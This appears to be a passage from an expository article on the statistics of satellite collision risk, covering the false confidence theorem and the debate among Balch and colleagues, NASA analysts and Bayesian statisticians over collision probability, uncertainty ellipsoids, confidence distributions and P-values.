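Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a general property of probability. Their false confidence theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability density with a finite peak over an unknown quantity. Whatever the true value is, there is a false statement that the method gives a probability of at least 99% in at least 95% of repeated data sets. The same holds for any other two percentages below 100%.

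In the proof, the posterior density stays below some height in at least 95% of data sets. A region around the truth can be made small enough that its size multiplied by that height is at most 1%. In those data sets, the region gets a probability of at most 1%, so the false statement that the truth lies outside it gets at least 99%. For example, if a scale's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one gram and the prior is flat, the posterior density never exceeds 0.4 per gram. An interval 0.025 grams wide around the true weight therefore gets a probability of at most 1%, whatever the scale shows.

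Nobody would ask about that interval without already knowing the weight. Balch and colleagues accept this, but reply that analysts do not choose their question, since the sizes of the two satellites determine what counts as a collision. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) also rejects the charge that the theorem concerns only trivial statements. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) reports that the more extreme cases involve non-linear functions of several unknowns, and the distance between two objects is such a function of their coordinates. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) only partly answers the question in its title.

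The theorem shows that there is always some false statement likely to be assigned a high probability, but it doesn't show this for any particular statement. The case against collision probability therefore rests mainly on the direct hits it misses.

### Ellipsoids instead of probabilities

Probabilities of a collision and of a miss must add up to 100%, so poor data that give little support to a collision give a lot to a miss. Balch and colleagues propose a rule without this property, based on uncertainty ellipsoids that operators already used for screening. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations from a satellite's estimated position contains the true position about 99.9% of the time. If two such ellipsoids do not overlap, after allowing for the satellites' size, a collision can happen only if at least one ellipsoid does not contain its satellite's true position. An operator who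 acts on every overlap will therefore fail to act on at most 0.227% of collision courses, however noisy the data are.

Noisier data make the ellipsoids larger, so it is harder to declare a pass safe. When the ellipsoids overlap, the method gives no confidence to either a collision or a safe pass, much as a credal set can give a low lower probability and a high upper one. The operator can then move the satellite, or collect more tracking data and check again. The guarantee assumes that errors are normally distributed, of known size and without systematic bias. These assumptions can fail if positions are predicted too far ahead or from too little data.

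### One pass, two intervals

*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) compares the two approaches on a simplified model from *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016). Two objects collide if they pass within 2.00 units of each other. The true distance is 1.99, so they will just touch. The tracking data give a distance of 5.00, with $\sigma = 2.5$ in each direction.

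With a flat prior, the posterior probability of a collision is about 5%, and the 90% interval for the distance runs from 2.01 to 9.57. This interval leaves out every distance at which the objects would collide, including the true distance.

Cunen and colleagues prefer a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but has correct coverage by construction. For each possible true distance, it gives the probability of getting an estimate of 5.00 or more. At a true distance of 2.00, this probability is 22%, so the data are weak evidence against a collision. The 90% interval contains the distances at which the probability is between 5% and 95%. It starts at 0.00, because the probability there is already 13.5%, and ends at 8.63.

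The intervals differ because noise usually makes objects look farther apart than they are. With a true distance of 1.99, the root-mean-square estimated distance in this example is about 4.1. The flat-prior posterior adds the noise again, giving a root-mean-square distance of about 6.1. The median distance is 5.61 under the posterior and 4.29 under the confidence distribution.

A 90% interval is supposed to be wrong 10% of the time, so one failure proves little. The frequency of failures is more informative, and Cunen and colleagues simulated 100,000 data sets at each of several noise levels. The posterior probability of a miss rose with the noise. At $\sigma = 2.5$, about 22% of data sets led to a posterior probability of at least 95% that the objects would miss. Above a $\sigma$ of about 6.2, all of them did. The confidence distribution assigned at least 95% confidence to a miss in only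 about 5% of data sets, whatever the noise level.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) point out in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that confidence distributions can also give false confidence. If the true distance is 2, the false statement that it is below 1.5 or above 2.5 tends to get high confidence. The guarantee covers only one-sided statements, such as "the distance is at most 2". Operators need only a one-sided statement, as Martin and colleagues acknowledge, so the objection does not affect the decision about a collision.

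### NASA's reply

NASA's analysts agree that a low probability based on poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare such a probability to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large parking lot. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has checked where they are.

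Hejduk and colleagues use the probability to identify dangerous passes. Their default is to leave the satellite alone until good data show a danger, because manoeuvres interrupt the mission and carry risks of their own, including stuck thrusters. They also note that the catalogue contains only about 22,000 of the roughly 500,000 pieces of debris at least one centimetre across. Nobody can track the rest, so operators already accept roughly 95% of the potential collisions without any warning. In their view, an uncertain pass adds little to that risk.

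To measure the burden of more cautious rules, they applied three rules to about 11,000 past events involving 12 NASA spacecraft, concentrating on passes with diluted probabilities. The first rule uses the ordinary collision probability. The second uses the highest probability that any smaller uncertainty would give for the same estimated distance. The third requires action whenever a 95% ellipse around the estimate touches the collision circle.

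| Days before closest approach | Ordinary probability above 1 in 10,000 | Highest probability above 1 in 10,000 | 95% ellipse touches the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 | 59 | 111 | 378 |

The gap was much wider in records from October 2018 to December 2023. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) used an ellipse of three standard deviations. One day before closest approach, satellites at 600 to 800 kilometres had 1.1 events per spacecraft per year under the ordinary rule and 78 under the ellipse rule. At 350 to 500 kilometres, the figures were 7.8 and 247. Hejduk and Snow consider the last figure, about two manoeuvres every three days, more than operators would, or perhaps could, accept.

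Using the highest probability would add only 1.1 events a year in the upper band and 3.5 in the lower one, which Hejduk and Snow think operators could manage. But this rule doesn't certify safety either, because it keeps the estimated distance fixed as the uncertainty shrinks, whereas better tracking of a real collision course would also move that estimate closer to zero. At an uncertainty of $100R$, the rule would still miss about 83% of direct hits.

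Balch and colleagues call NASA's position an "ill-advised tolerance to blind risk", although they accept that current tracking may not allow operators to keep both collisions and manoeuvres rare. The comparison with untracked debris is also imperfect, because operators can't avoid debris that nobody has found, but they can often get more data on an object already in the catalogue. NASA's argument is a reasonable defence of doing nothing about an uncertain pass, but it doesn't show that the pass is safe.

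### The Bayesian reply

The prior is partly to blame. Elkantassi and Davison (2021) point out in *Space Oddity?* that a flat prior over an infinite plane expresses a belief that the second object will pass infinitely far away. The Bayesian statistician Michael Evans, reviewing the paper behind the simplified model, argues that analysts should use proper priors based on expert knowledge and checked against data (*Review of Martin, Ryan (2019) False confidence, non-additive beliefs*). The critics partly agree. According to *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), false confidence disappears if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model.

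However, a better prior does not necessarily raise the collision probability. Carpenter and colleagues spread the prior evenly over the area that operators screen for close passes. The probability of a collision before any tracking is then typically about one in a million, and the posterior is usually close to the one from a flat prior.

Suppose real passes do follow this prior, and the uncertainty is $100R$. The collision probability is then at most about one in 20,000. Among passes with that probability, one in 20,000 ends in a collision, so the Bayesian number is right. But an operator with a threshold of one in 10,000 dismisses every pass, including every real collision course, so the miss rate is 100%.

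Evans's view of evidence helps explain this. He measures evidence by how far the data move a probability up or down, not by how high it ends up. In this example, an estimated distance near zero raises the probability of a collision from one in a million to one in 20,000. That 50-fold increase counts as evidence for a collision, even though a miss remains far more likely.

Whether to manoeuvre also depends on costs. Elkantassi and Davison show that a threshold of one in 10,000 makes sense if avoiding a collision is worth about 10,000 times the cost of an unnecessary manoeuvre. With a trustworthy prior for each pass, this comparison would determine when to act, and they say a Bayesian approach would then be appropriate. Balch and colleagues doubt that such priors will be available soon. When Carpenter and colleagues estimated a prior from past passes, they got an average miss distance of 5.3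 kilometres, which they found surprisingly small and attributed to possible numerical problems.

An operator can combine probabilities with error rates without a prior for each pass. In an example from Hejduk and Snow, a satellite's lifetime risk of being hit by a trackable object is 4 in 10,000, based on debris models. A rule that detects 90% of direct hits would reduce that risk to about 4 in 100,000.

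### Tests on real passes

Records of real encounters contain almost no collisions, so Carpenter and colleagues constructed test cases. They took 19,317 recorded encounters, shifted the objects in each one onto a collision course, and created a matching near miss. A P-value distinguished the collisions from the near misses better than the collision probability did. The P-value here is roughly the probability that objects on the edge of a collision would look at least as far apart as the observed pair does. Half of the test cases were collisions, however, so the test does not show how many alarms to expect in practice.

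*Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, by Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, compares the two measures on a NASA dataset of 76,225 conjunctions (close passes), about 12 hours before closest approach. With a threshold of one in 10,000 for both, the collision probability flagged 315 passes and the P-value flagged 11,576. These included all 315, because the collision probability is never higher than the P-value, as the paper proves. Raising the P-value threshold to 10% cut its alarms to 5,246 but missed 79 of the 315. Since the dataset contains no recorded collisions, nobody can say whether leaving out those 79 was a mistake.

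Better tracking would reduce the conflict. When Elkantassi and colleagues cut every standard deviation tenfold without changing the estimated positions, the number of alarms from the P-value at a threshold of one in 10,000 fell from 11,576 to 1,791. The probability rule also benefits from precision. To miss no more than 1% of direct hits with that rule at a threshold of one in 10,000, operators need an uncertainty of at most about $7R$, or 35 metres for a combined radius $R$ of five metres. With poorer data, an operator can truthfully say that a pass will probably be a miss, but cannot certify it as safe.
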